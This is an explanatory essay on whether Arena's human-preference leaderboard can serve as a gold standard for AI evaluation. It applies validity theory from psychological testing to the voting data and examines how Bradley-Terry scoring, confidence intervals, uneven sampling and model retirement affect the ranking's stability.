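# Can a preference leaderboard be a gold standard for AI evaluation?

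## What is a preference leaderboard, and what would make it a gold standard?

A preference leaderboard is a public ranking of AI models based on people's choices between the models' answers. A visitor to a website asks a question, reads two answers without knowing which models produced them, and votes for the better one. A statistical procedure then turns many such votes into one score per model. Most of the models are large language models, the text-generating systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, but the same method now also ranks image and video generators.

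The largest preference leaderboard is Arena, which began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. In a January 2026 funding announcement, LMArena wrote that AI labs trust the platform as "a gold-standard for evaluating real-world model performance". This is a stronger claim than saying the platform is popular or useful, because a gold standard is a measure that people trust enough to check other measures against.

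### One battle

Arena calls a single comparison a battle. Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026) describes the steps. Suppose a visitor wants help with a letter to her landlord about a broken boiler. She types her request into the chat box, and two unnamed models each answer. One answer might be short and firm, and the other might be a page long, with headings and a friendlier tone. She can then vote or send a follow-up message to both models.

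*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), a study of Arena's votes from 2023 and 2024, describes four voting buttons: A is better, B is better, tie, and both are bad. After a visitor votes, the site reveals the names of the two models and sends the visitor's next prompt to a new pair. The platform chooses the models in each pair.

Arena's ranking counts only votes cast while the models are anonymous, according to its *FAQ*, so it excludes votes from the mode in which visitors pick two named models to compare. Since March 2026, Arena has also turned 10% of its direct chats, in which a visitor talks to one model, into battles between two randomly drawn models, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). Votes from these battles have counted towards the ranking since 12 May. These battles have longer and harder prompts than ordinary ones, and Arena discards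 those that voters skip, so each counted vote is a choice of A or B.

Labs can enter unreleased models anonymously under code names and see the results privately. Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a model must generally be publicly available and have at least 1,000 votes, typically more, to appear on the public leaderboard. Arena computes the scores with a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each competitor a single strength rating, much like a chess rating.

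### From Berkeley project to company

Chatbot Arena came out of a research collective called LMSYS and a computing laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley. It launched in May 2023 and about a year later had over 800,000 votes on more than 90 models (LMSYS, 2024). In September 2024 the project moved to its own website, which LMSYS said would give it more independence (*Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena*, 2024). The Berkeley researchers who led it formed a company, Arena Intelligence Inc., in April 2025. The site then had about a million visitors a month, according to McKay's *Chatbot Arena Rebrands as LMArena, Becomes a Company*.

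Arena has grown quickly since then. When it dropped the "LM" from its name on 28 January 2026, the company reported more than 5 million monthly users in 150 countries. Five months later its chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, wrote in *$100M in eight months* that it had over 10 million monthly visitors and had collected more than 700 million conversations and 82 million votes since the start. That is roughly one vote for every eight or nine conversations, partly because many conversations take place in modes without voting. The company has outside investors and earns its revenue by selling evaluations, including to the labs whose models it ranks.

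The 82 million votes cover text, images, video and more, so any one board has far fewer. On 22 November 2026, the text board of Arena (2026) had 9,241,799 votes and listed 427 models. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points, and the model in tenth place had 1,501. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly digest of the rankings for Chinese readers, noted that the seven-point gap between first and second place was within the confidence interval. It also warned that the list reflects users' subjective preferences and is not an absolute test of ability.

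Arena's site lists thirteen boards besides an overall one, including boards for web development, image editing, document analysis and online search. It added a board for 3D work on 24 November. The agent board, which covers models that carry out tasks in many steps, is not strictly a preference leaderboard, because it uses signals from users' and models' behaviour, such as file downloads and retries, as well as expressed preference. Most of the debate is about the text board, which is the oldest kind.

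### The case for counting votes

The usual alternative is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with an answer key. Its makers write hundreds or thousands of questions, put the same ones to every model and count the correct answers. Anyone can repeat the test without a crowd of voters, and a wrong answer counts as wrong even if it is pleasant to read.

Fixed sets of questions become less useful over time, however. Language models learn from most of the text on the public internet, so questions posted online can end up in their training data. A model may then do well because it was trained on the test questions, a problem known as contamination. LMSYS gave this as its main reason for building another evaluation, in which real people continuously submit new prompts and there is no fixed list to leak. In a June 2025 introduction to the site, LMArena said that around 70% of each month's prompts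 were new and argued that no lab can plan for what its model will face.

Blind voting also supports the case, because voters who do not know which answer came from a famous company cannot reward the name, and a lab's admirers cannot simply select its model and vote for it. LMArena adds that the voters are unpaid. They judge answers to questions they chose to ask, which is some reason to think they care about the result.

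Much of what people want from an assistant has no answer key, including the letter to the landlord, a poem, a travel plan or advice on a quarrel. In its documentation for a similar voting tool, the chip maker NVIDIA recommends blind comparisons for subjective judgments, and other methods when there is a true answer and a metric that captures it. This is sensible advice, but it means that votes are most needed where it is hardest to check whether the voters are right, which is a problem for anyone who hopes for a gold standard. Many everyday requests also have both subjective and factual parts. The tone of the letter, for example, is a matter of taste, but the notice period it cites is either correct or not.

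### What "gold standard" means

The term "gold standard" is most familiar from medical testing. Researchers developing a quick blood test for a disease need to know which of their patients have it. Often they cannot observe that directly, so they compare the new test with the best established one, such as a biopsy, which they call the gold standard. They report how many of the patients with a positive biopsy also tested positive on the blood test, and how many of those with a negative biopsy tested negative.

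The biopsy can itself be wrong, and a test that shares its errors can then score higher than a more accurate one. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients have the disease, and the biopsy detects 90 of them, misses ten, and correctly clears the 900 who are healthy. A perfect blood test would flag all 100, but measured against the biopsy, it would appear to raise ten false alarms. A worse blood test that missed the same ten patients as the biopsy would agree with it in every case and appear perfect.

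Medicine still uses imperfect gold standards because the alternative is often to have no reference at all. This is workable when there is some knowledge of how large the reference's errors are and in which direction they run. It would be unreasonable to ask more of a preference leaderboard. But two automated judges could differ in the same way as the two blood tests. If voters systematically favored confident answers, for example, a judge with the same bias would match the leaderboard very well, and a judge without it would seem to be making mistakes.

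The question on the text board is "Which model is the best at everyday chat?", and being good at everyday chat is much harder to define than a disease. Researchers who study measurement call this kind of quality a construct, meaning one that someone wants to measure but cannot observe directly, like intelligence or the usefulness of an answer. Reliability is the degree to which repeating the measurement gives the same result. Validity, or construct validity, is the degree to which evidence supports reading the score as a measure of the construct.

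A measurement can be reliable without being valid. A thermometer next to an oven may show the same temperature every evening and still be useless for deciding whether to wear a coat. Collecting more votes mainly makes a leaderboard more reliable. Nine million votes can establish quite precisely which models these voters prefer on these prompts. Another nine million of the same kind would make that result more precise, but wouldn't help establish whether the preferred model is also more useful.

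### Three jobs for one ranking

How valid a leaderboard has to be, and in what respect, depends on what people use it for. Discussions of Arena tend to conflate three uses.

One role of a gold standard, in the medical sense, is to serve as a reference for calibrating other tests. Human votes are slow to collect, so people want automated scores that predict them. In July 2026, Arena introduced its own, AutoEval, which supplies what the company calls "calibrated" ratings while the votes for a new model are still coming in (Arena, 2026). The votes are the natural standard for judging such scores, but any bias in them passes into every test tuned to match them.

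A leaderboard can also act as an arbiter of which model is best. Buyers use it this way, and so do journalists reporting that one company has overtaken another. In this role, it has to rank the models correctly but doesn't have to establish whether any of them is good. Even ranking them takes some precision, since ten models are within 26 points of each other.

The leaderboard's remaining job is to help labs decide what to release. A lab can enter several unreleased versions of a model, look at their scores and release one of them. Arena presents this as a benefit to the public, whose votes, according to its FAQ, can "directly influence which models move forward". The lab needs to know more than a reader who uses the leaderboard as an arbiter, because it wants to know both which version people prefer and whether that version is good enough to put in front of customers.

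The study by Chen and colleagues shows how the same votes can serve one of these purposes and fail another. They took 1,260,967 votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on pairs of models that stayed the same throughout, because each was either a dated, fixed version or had public weights. Any shift in the verdicts therefore had to come from the voters, their prompts or the site. The share of "both are bad" votes rose in all fourteen pairs that were often compared in both years, and from 15.5% to 23.3% across those pairs overall. Yet in 2024, when the data are densest, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend.

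Chen and colleagues conclude that people became harder to please as AI in general improved. The evidence is fairly good. The trend appears in each of the seven most common languages, holds after adjusting for prompt difficulty, and shows up within the same voter over time. However, the data identify voters only by network address, which several people may share, and include labels for the prompts but not their text.

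The voting did well as an arbiter here, at least on reliability, because the order of the models stayed the same while voters' expectations rose. A lab might release a model only if fewer than one in five battles ends in "both are bad". Taken together, the fourteen pairs would have passed that test in 2023 and failed it in 2024, though none of the models had changed. The lab would have mistaken its users' rising standards for a fault in its product. A rule that compared the new model with the lab's current one, in blind votes from the same weeks, would have been much safer.

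Much of the drift in the absolute verdicts can be removed. Chen and colleagues used other unchanged models to estimate each month's drift and subtracted it, which cut the average rise from 1.40 percentage points a month to 0.19. A lab could do the same, but it would need the individual votes, because a model's rank doesn't show how many people disliked both of the answers they saw.

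## What has to be shown before a leaderboard score counts as valid?

The "both are bad" votes that Chen and colleagues studied came from the same battles as the choices between models, but only the choices held steady. So whether Arena's votes are valid depends on what someone wants to conclude from them. Psychologists and educators faced this problem with personality, intelligence and school tests, and the standards they developed apply fairly directly to a leaderboard.

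### Constructs and criteria

In the early 1950s, a committee of the American Psychological Association tried to specify what researchers should investigate before publishing a test, and introduced the term "construct validity". Two of its members, Cronbach and Meehl, explained the term in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). They start from the simplest way to check a test, which is to compare its scores with a criterion, an outcome the tester already cares about. For example, an employer may not care whether applicants can manipulate blocks, but has a reason to use a block test if its scores predict who will do the job well.

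Validating a test against a criterion works only if people accept the criterion as an adequate definition of what they want to measure. Anxiety and intelligence have no such criterion, and checking each imperfect measure against another could go on forever. Cronbach and Meehl proposed working out what else should be true if the test measured the construct, then finding out whether it is.

"Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" gives the example of a test that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. If the tester claims only that the test predicts sweating, the correlation is enough evidence. If the tester calls it a measure of proneness to anxiety, the correlation is not enough, because the test might instead pick out students with high academic ambitions. The anxiety explanation becomes much more plausible than the ambition one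 if the scores also correlate with an established anxiety scale and with other students' ratings of tenseness, but hardly at all with career aims or social class. A measure should agree with other measures of the same quality, which researchers now call convergent evidence, and agree less with measures of different qualities, which they call discriminant evidence.

Correlations can sometimes show how much of the variation in a test's scores is irrelevant to what the test is meant to measure, because the square of a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. If creativity by definition has nothing to do with knowledge, and a creativity test correlates 0.40 with an arithmetic test, then at least 16% of the reliable variation in the creativity scores is irrelevant to creativity. The same calculation would apply to a leaderboard whose scores correlated 0.40 with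 the length of models' answers, but only if usefulness were defined as independent of length, and some answers are longer because they contain more that the reader needs.

A criterion can also be a starting point that people later outgrow. People first trusted thermometers because the readings roughly matched how hot things felt to the touch. Thermometers then turned out to agree with one another better than people did, and to give nearly the same melting point for every sample of a material, so we now believe the thermometer when it disagrees with touch. Votes may likewise be a sensible first check on automated scores without being the permanent standard. But the evidence for trusting thermometers over touch didn't come from touch, and an automated score judged only by how well it matches votes can't be shown to be better than votes.

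### Interpretations and uses

Cronbach and Meehl thought it naive to ask whether a test is valid, because one validates "a principle for making inferences" from the test, and some inferences can be sound while others fail. Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, developed this into a broader theory. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), he locates validity in the meaning of scores and in the actions people base on them. He applies it to any summary of consistent performance, including measures of the quality of objects such as artworks, so it also covers a ranking of AI models.

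Messick describes two ways a score can go wrong. The first, construct underrepresentation, is leaving out part of what the score is meant to measure. A vote after one or two exchanges, for example, reflects little about whether a model stays consistent over weeks of use. The second, construct-irrelevant variance, is measuring something else as well, as when a history exam is so hard to read that it partly tests reading. On a leaderboard, answers that win votes through their formatting would be a likely case.

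He also treats the consequences of using a test as evidence about its validity, though a bad consequence doesn't always make the test less valid. Suppose a small lab loses customers because its model ranks low. If the model is less useful, the ranking is correct, and whether to help small labs is a policy question. If the model ranks low because its answers look plain, the lab's loss comes from a flaw in the measurement.

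The testing profession largely adopted this view. Its joint standards define validity as the degree to which evidence and theory "support the interpretations of test scores for proposed uses of tests" (reported in Shepard, *Evaluating test validity*, 2016). But Cizek argues in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use* (2016) that what a score means and whether a use of it is justified are incompatible concerns, and that calling both "validity" has held back theory and practice.

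The blood test for prostate-specific antigen, discussed in *Validation of educational assessments* (Cook and Hatala, 2016), shows why the two questions are worth keeping separate. The test is highly reliable and strongly associated with prostate cancer, but doctors no longer widely recommend it for screening. Antigen levels are often elevated in men without cancer, the test leads to unnecessary biopsies, and treating the cancers it finds often doesn't improve the outcome. It is still useful for monitoring the disease in men who have already been treated.

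### Four steps from a vote to a decision

Michael Kane, a researcher in educational testing, suggested that people decide which evidence to collect first by writing down their interpretation of a score as an argument. *An Argument-based Approach to Validation* (Kane, 1990) gives the example of a college that tests new students in algebra, then sends those who pass to calculus and the rest to a remedial course. The obvious assumptions are that calculus requires algebra, that the test measures it, and that the pass mark is in the right place. The college also assumes that the remedial course works. If the course teaches nothing, the placement scheme is useless even if the test is perfectly accurate. Kane thinks that unstated assumptions like this cause the most trouble, and that research should concentrate on whichever assumptions are most doubtful.

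Kane's framework, in the later form that Cook and Hatala describe, has four steps: scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and decision. The table applies them to a preference leaderboard.

| Step | What has to be true | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | Votes record real preferences, and the formula combines them soundly | Voters repeat their verdicts when they see the same pair again; scores predict the results of new battles | Bots or organised voting; models that beat each other in a circle, which no single ranking can represent |
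| Generalisation | Other voters and other prompts would give the same ranking | The same order in separate samples of people, languages and topics | An order that changes with the topic or the group |
| Extrapolation | The preferred model is also more useful or more often correct | Trials in which people do better work with higher-ranked models | Voters who often choose wrong answers; scores that rise while performance at real tasks doesn't |
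| Decision | Acting on the ranking does more good than the alternatives, side effects included | Buyers who follow the ranking do better than those who choose another way | Costs or harms that cancel the benefit; labs that train models to win votes at the expense of quality |

Evidence for one step, such as a large number of votes, doesn't make up for a lack of it at another.

### The hospital's argument

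Suppose a hospital wants an assistant to draft discharge letters and answer patients' questions about them. Someone on the purchasing committee writes, "A is 15 points above B, so our hospital should buy A." On the chess rating scale, where a 400-point gap means odds of ten to one, a 15-point lead means A wins about 52 of every 100 battles that have a winner.

The committee first has to believe that those 52 voters really preferred A. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analyses 135,634 votes cast on Arena between April and July 2025. The first answer won 35.8% of the battles and the second won 36.7%, so position made little difference. But over 1,000 of the prompts were bare greetings such as "hi there", and voters still picked a winner in 79% of those battles. Jung and colleagues take this as a sign of arbitrary choices that add noise to the ranking.

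That is not enough to undermine the hospital's first step. Greetings make up less than 1% of the data, and some voters may really have preferred a warmer hello. Arbitrary votes also favor neither model, so they pull results towards 50-50 and make gaps look smaller than they are. A bias towards one model would be far more serious. If A and B were equal, switching two votes in every hundred from B to A would produce the whole 15-point lead.

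Next, the committee has to believe that the hospital's staff and patients would agree with Arena's visitors. Jung and colleagues sorted the prompts into 53 topics and found that about 30% concerned programming and software, and that the ranking of models varied by topic. A model can easily lead another overall while losing to it on medical prompts. Suppose one in twenty battles between A and B is medical. If A wins only 40% of those and 52.8% of the others, it still wins about 52% overall.

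There may be too few medical battles to solve this by looking at them alone, since a hundred votes leave a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. Closely matched models pose a related difficulty. Cook and Hatala note that an assessment is typically less reliable in a group of similar people than in a varied one, so a leaderboard that very reliably separates the best of several hundred models from the worst may still be poor at separating two near the top.

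The extrapolation step is harder. The hospital needs letters that are complete and correct, but a patient who asks about a drug interaction usually can't tell which of two fluent answers is wrong. The hospital could test this step by having doctors check letters from both models against the patients' records, without knowing which model wrote which. A's lead would have some bearing on the purchase if A left out fewer allergies and got fewer doses wrong, but the hospital should ignore the lead if A left out more allergies.

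Even if voters caught every error, the score wouldn't reflect how serious each one was, because every battle counts the same. Suppose A makes a dangerous mistake in 2% of its answers and B in 1%, so the hospital would get twice as many dangerous mistakes from A. If voters always voted against these mistakes, A's extra ones would lose it at most one battle in a hundred, which it could win back with a slightly friendlier tone.

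The decision then also depends on factors that votes don't record, such as price, the protection of patients' data, and whether busy doctors will check the drafts. Like the college with its remedial course, the committee may also be taking for granted that it should buy one of the two models. Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026), in *The Trust Paradox*, interviewed eight computer science researchers about leaderboards, and seven of them wanted to see costs. The researchers preferred rankings based on human votes to those based on fixed tests, but they still distrusted leaderboards and used them as rough aids while relying mainly on colleagues' recommendations. Eight people recruited through one university and its contacts can't represent the field, but it is reasonable to use leaderboards as they do.

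Using the leaderboard to choose models for a trial is reasonable because a modest claim needs less support, as Kane argues about tests in general in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013). "A and B both rank near the top, so let's try both on our own letters" requires only that the leaderboard can separate strong models from weak ones. It doesn't matter much whether the 15-point gap is real, because the hospital will use its own trial to choose between the two. Kane also points out that rejecting a use of a score doesn't necessarily invalidate the interpretation of the score, so the committee can accept that Arena's visitors prefer A and still buy B.

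### Is preference itself the construct?

A defender of the leaderboard might answer that these requirements are too strict, because "best at everyday chat" simply means the model whose answers people prefer. The votes would then settle which model is best, as an election settles who won, and they would be valid by definition. Cronbach and Meehl allow for this case, since people who accept a criterion as the definition of what they want to measure don't need construct validity.

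The argument does defend one claim, that visitors to Arena chose A's answers more often than B's on the prompts they brought. Experts who prefer B's answers haven't disproved it. For some purposes, that claim is most of what anyone wants to know. It is hard to see how one birthday poem could be better than another if the people it was written for like it less. A company whose chat app serves much the same public as Arena could also reasonably care about preference for its own sake.

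But even this claim isn't true by definition. Votes can be faked or miscounted, as in an election, and the scoring step covers those risks. An Arena score is also a statistical estimate based on each model's results against many opponents, so the gap between A and B depends on more than their battles with each other. And expecting next month's visitors to prefer A as well is a prediction, which could be wrong.

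A deeper problem with defining preference as a vote is that the definition can leave out what we want to measure. Cronbach and Meehl consider a scientist who defines hunger as the time since an animal last ate. The measure can't be wrong about hunger defined that way, but it ignores how much energy the animal has used, so a scientist interested in the body's need for food won't accept it. Similarly, a tenant might vote for the firmer of two letters to her landlord, then learn that it cites the wrong notice period. She would probably want to withdraw her vote. If her preference is what she would choose knowing the facts, her vote was only evidence of it, and in this case misleading evidence. Messick rejects defining a construct by its measure for a similar reason, and treats any score as only one of many possible indicators of the construct.

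A defender of the leaderboard can define "preference" as the vote at that moment. The voter's later regret then doesn't count against the leaderboard, but it is unclear why a hospital should pay attention to the ranking. The argument doesn't show that people in general prefer A, that A is more useful or accurate, or that anyone should buy it. LMArena's description of its platform as a gold standard for "real-world model performance" is one of these broader claims, so it needs support from the other steps too.

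### How far AI evaluation meets these standards

Most ordinary benchmarks haven't passed such tests, though critics of preference leaderboards sometimes write as if they had. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) started with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model screened out the clearly irrelevant ones, leaving 522. Twenty-nine experts read these and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each article, the experts answered 21 questions about what it set out to measure, the tasks, the scoring and the conclusions.

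Most of the articles (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of the definitions were of contested ideas such as harmlessness. Only 53.4% of the articles gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to. 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. Most articles had one main reviewer, and in a sample of 46 that two people reviewed, agreement was 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. Still, 16% is so low that no plausible amount of disagreement between reviewers would raise it to an acceptable level.

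Arena compares well with this field in some respects. It publishes margins of error, and it constantly receives new prompts from people with something to ask. It does worse on Bean and colleagues' first recommendation, to define precisely what is being measured. Readers can interpret "best at everyday chat" differently, and evidence that satisfies someone who takes it to mean "pleasant" won't satisfy someone who takes it to mean "accurate". A single score per model also omits information that Bean and colleagues recommend reporting for benchmarks that rely on human raters: who the raters are, whether groups of them differ meaningfully, and how widely their opinions vary.

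In a second project, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks to test whether benchmarks meant to measure the same thing rank the models alike. Benchmarks for the same safety concept often agreed only weakly. Benchmarks for capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge often agreed as strongly with benchmarks for a different capability as with those for the same one. Accuracy rankings on BBQ, a widely reported test of social bias, looked more like the rankings on reasoning tests than those on other bias tests.

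Desai and colleagues excluded benchmarks that need human scoring, so they didn't test a preference leaderboard, but their results affect how to interpret one. If Arena's ranking matches a reasoning benchmark, that is weak evidence that votes track reasoning in particular, because rankings on most capability tests resemble each other. It would be more informative if the ranking agreed better with several measures of usefulness than with measures of length or formatting.

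The method used by Desai and colleagues also suggests a way to work without a gold standard. Because few if any benchmarks have been properly validated, they compare each one with a group of others instead of relying on a single reference. A leaderboard could be part of such a group, and its results could be corrected in light of the others.

The old rules for test manuals are a good guide to what a platform should provide. Cronbach and Meehl wanted publishers to state which interpretation they propose, how well they think the evidence supports it, and what that evidence is. They also endorsed the profession's request for separate evidence on each type of inference a publisher recommends. Arena already releases some of its votes, with labels for language and type of prompt, so outsiders such as Jung and colleagues can check the first two steps. To recommend the ranking to buyers, Arena would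 also need trials that connect scores with results at work. To recommend the ranking to labs as a guide to releases, it would need evidence that the versions people vote for serve customers better after launch.

Cronbach and Meehl put the burden of proof on whoever proposes the test. Without that proof, they would use a score at most to suggest conclusions that other evidence must confirm. The hospital that uses the leaderboard to choose two models for its own trial is following that advice.

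## How do votes become a ranking, and how stable is the ranking?

When the hospital's committee read a 15-point lead as 52 wins in every 100 battles, it relied on a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Most doubts about the ranking's stability are about whether Arena's battles meet the conditions under which the formula works.

### From votes to points

Ranking the models by their share of wins would be simpler, but a model that mostly met weak opponents would look better than it is. The Bradley-Terry model avoids this by estimating the strengths of all the models together. If model A has strength a and model B has strength b, then

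P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

where e is about 2.718. Equal strengths give 50%, and the probability approaches 100% as A's lead grows. Only the difference between the strengths matters.

To turn strengths into points like those in chess, Kargi and Salinas (2026), in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, multiply each one by 400/ln 10, which is about 174, and add 1,500. Arena has described adding 1,000 instead, but the constant makes no difference to the predictions. In points, the formula becomes

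P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) / 400))

A model that leads another by d points has an expected win rate of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) against it. A 15-point lead gives a win rate of 52.2%, and a 100-point lead gives 64.0%. Between closely matched models, every seven points of lead adds about one percentage point to the win rate.

A computer searches for the set of strengths that makes the recorded votes most probable, counting a tie as half a win for each side. With the best-fitting set, the formula predicts as many wins for each model as it actually had. With only two models, the lead is easy to calculate by hand. If A wins 64 of 100 battles against B, A leads by 100 points.

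With three models, the fitted strengths may not match every win rate. Suppose A wins 60 of 100 battles against B, B wins 60 of 100 against C, and A and C never meet. Each win rate implies a gap of about 70 points, so A leads C by about 141 points, and the formula predicts that A would win 69% of their battles. If A and C then play 100 battles and split them evenly, no three strengths can match all the results. The best fit puts 23 points between A and B and another 23 between B and C. It predicts that A beats B 53% of the time, though A won 60%, and that A beats C 57% of the time, though A won half.

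The treatment of ties also affects the scores. Arena's standard table counts a tie as half a win for each model, which pulls results towards 50-50. In the table for 9–15 November 2026, 29 points separate first place from tenth. In a version that leaves out ties, the gap is 36 points. Leaving out ties removes about a quarter of the leading models' votes and moves one Anthropic model from eleventh place to ninth.

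### How many models are tied for first?

Every score comes with a confidence interval, a range that allows for the luck involved in which votes happened to come in. LMArena's published ranking code uses 95% intervals. If Arena could repeat the whole process many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the score that an unlimited number of similar votes would produce. These were the top ten text models for 16–22 November 2026, according to IT之家:

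| Rank | Model | Score | Interval | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 1527 | 1517–1537 | 4,262 |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon (High) | 1520 | 1515–1525 | 27,193 |
| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon (High) | 1513 | 1504–1522 | 5,555 |
| 4 | Muse Wonder (Max) | 1511 | 1505–1517 | 16,158 |
| 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 (High) | 1506 | 1500–1512 | 18,286 |
| 6 | Claude Fable 5 (High) | 1504 | 1500–1508 | 45,315 |
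| 7 | Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | 1503 | 1494–1512 | 5,216 |
| 8 | Claude Opus 4.6 (High) | 1503 | 1500–1506 | 84,188 |
| 9 | Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | 1503 | 1498–1508 | 22,408 |
| 10 | Claude Opus 4.7 (High) | 1501 | 1497–1505 | 64,074 |

The intervals of Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Neon overlap with the leader's, and Muse Wonder's just touches it, so four models are tied for first by this rule. The intervals of the models ranked fifth to tenth all overlap with one another, so their order means very little.

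However, two scores can differ reliably even when their intervals overlap. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the margin of error on their difference is the square root of the sum of their squared margins. For Gemini 4 Carbon and Muse Wonder, that margin is about 12 points and the gap is 16, which is fairly good evidence that Carbon is ahead. The seven-point gap between Carbon and Argon is well within its margin of about 11.

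Arena expresses the uncertainty as a rank spread, the best and worst ranks that the intervals allow. A model's best rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. Its worst rank is one plus the number of other models whose interval reaches above the bottom of its own. Arena calls two models tied if their rank spreads overlap, even if their intervals do not. In the table for 9–15 November, the leader's spread was 1–3, and the spreads of the models from fourth to eighth all began at 3. The leader was therefore tied with seven models under Arena's rule, though its interval overlapped with only two.

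More votes narrow the intervals, but slowly. For closely matched models, the margin is roughly 680 divided by the square root of the number of votes. A model with the minimum of 1,000 votes has a margin of about 21 points, almost as large as the gap between first place and tenth. Separating two models seven points apart takes about 19,000 votes for each, and a two-point gap takes over 200,000, far more than any of the top ten has. Narrower boards have fewer votes. On one Arena board, the leading model had only 1,022 votes, and eight models had rank spreads that included first place.

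New models are the hardest to place. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max entered the text board in fifth place at the start of August 2026, with 1496 points. Five weeks later, IT之家 listed it in 22nd place, with 1480 points. Some falls like this are to be expected, because a model that enters near the top is more likely than others to have been lucky. By late November, it had gained four points but dropped four more places because stronger models had arrived. A model's score is therefore a better guide to its progress over time than its rank, though the score is also relative to the other models.

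### What the formula takes for granted

The intervals account for random variation in the votes, but not for errors that would recur however many votes came in. Several conditions must hold to rule out those errors, and Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) discuss these conditions at length in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. Most of these researchers work at Cohere, whose models Arena ranks.

One condition for a reliable ranking is that the results are a fair sample of how each model performs. Labs violate this condition when they test several private variants and publish only the best score, because this selects for luck as well as quality.

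The calculation also requires a chain of opponents connecting every pair of models. Gemini 4 Carbon has presumably never faced the chatbots of 2023, but it has faced models that faced older ones, and so on back to 2023. If the models split into two groups that never met, the votes couldn't show how the groups compare. The calculation would also break down if one group won every battle against the other, because raising the winning group's scores would always improve the fit.

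Singh and colleagues simulated 2,000 battles between seven models whose true strengths they had set. When any model could face any other, the fitted order was correct. When they restricted the pairings, the four weakest models were ranked in the wrong places. Removing many models from Arena could thin out its network of comparisons in the same way. But a new model on Arena typically faces many current ones, so the network seems much more likely to have a few weak links between distant generations of models than to split completely.

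The formula also gives each model a single strength, so it cannot represent preferences that go in a circle, which can arise even when every voter is consistent. Suppose a third of the prompts are about code, a third about writing, and a third about mathematics. From best to worst, voters rank three models A, B, C on code; B, C, A on writing; and C, A, B on mathematics. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each two times in three.

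If all pairs meet equally often, the best fit gives all three models the same score and predicts 50-50 for every pair, which is wrong each time. More worryingly, if A and B meet three times as often as the other pairs, A comes out 67 points ahead of B, even though the models haven't changed.

The ranking also depends on which models are included. Suppose the company behind B releases a near-copy of it, and all pairs again meet equally often. A now has two opponents that it usually beats and ends up 58 points ahead of C. The formula then predicts that A beats C in 58% of their battles, but A wins only a third of them.

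Real preferences are unlikely to be this circular, because Arena's models differ greatly in overall quality. A model from 2026 probably beats one from 2023 at nearly everything. But the models near the top are almost equal overall, so differences in how well they handle particular topics can easily decide their order. A buyer choosing between two models would do better to look at the votes between those two on relevant prompts, if there are enough such votes.

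### What reweighting can fix

Arena doesn't show all models equally often. In early 2025, Singh and colleagues found that the most heavily sampled models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of a day's battles, while the figure for Reka, a small startup, never exceeded 3.3%. Under Arena's current rules, public models typically have equal chances of being shown, but the platform can show new and leading models more often. Showing new models more often makes sense because their scores are the least certain.

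Uneven numbers of comparisons can still distort a ranking. The University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) reports that researchers there found Bradley-Terry rankings accurate only when each model had the same number of comparisons. Glicko, a rating system used in e-sports, gave more consistent results when the numbers were uneven. In theory, uneven numbers make some Bradley-Terry scores less precise but don't bias them, as long as the formula's conditions hold. When those conditions fail, as in the circle of three models, uneven numbers can do more harm.

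In July 2025, Arena announced an improved reweighting scheme that weights each battle in inverse proportion to how often battles of its kind appear. In the circle example, this would cut the weight of each battle between A and B to a third and remove A's 67-point lead. The scheme also widens the intervals, because the scores depend more on the rarer battles. Arena now states in its rules that its scores "remain unbiased" however it sets the sampling probabilities.

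The claim is reasonable for sampling probabilities. It doesn't cover the near-copy of B, because A's lead in that case came from weighting every pair equally. It is also harder to defend when Arena stops showing a model altogether.

### Retired models and changing prompts

Arena retires models from its battles when, for example, a newer version exists or several companies offer better and cheaper models. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 public models on the platform between January 2024 and April 2025 had almost stopped appearing in battles, though the platform's code listed only 47 as retired. Arena now promises in its rules to publish a list of all retired models.

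To see how retirement could affect a ranking, Singh and colleagues simulated four models, A to D, on two kinds of task. Each pair's win rate differed between the tasks. For example, B beat D 90% of the time on the first task but only 20% on the second. The first phase of battles consisted mostly of the first task, and the second phase shifted towards the second task. In one version, all four models took part throughout. In the other, D retired after the first phase, which moved B and C up the final ranking and A and D down.

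Singh and colleagues ran the simulation with LMArena's older ranking code, which the platform has since replaced with a version that includes reweighting. Arena's statement about unbiased scores appears in its general rules and doesn't mention the simulation, but it is the obvious reply and worth testing as one.

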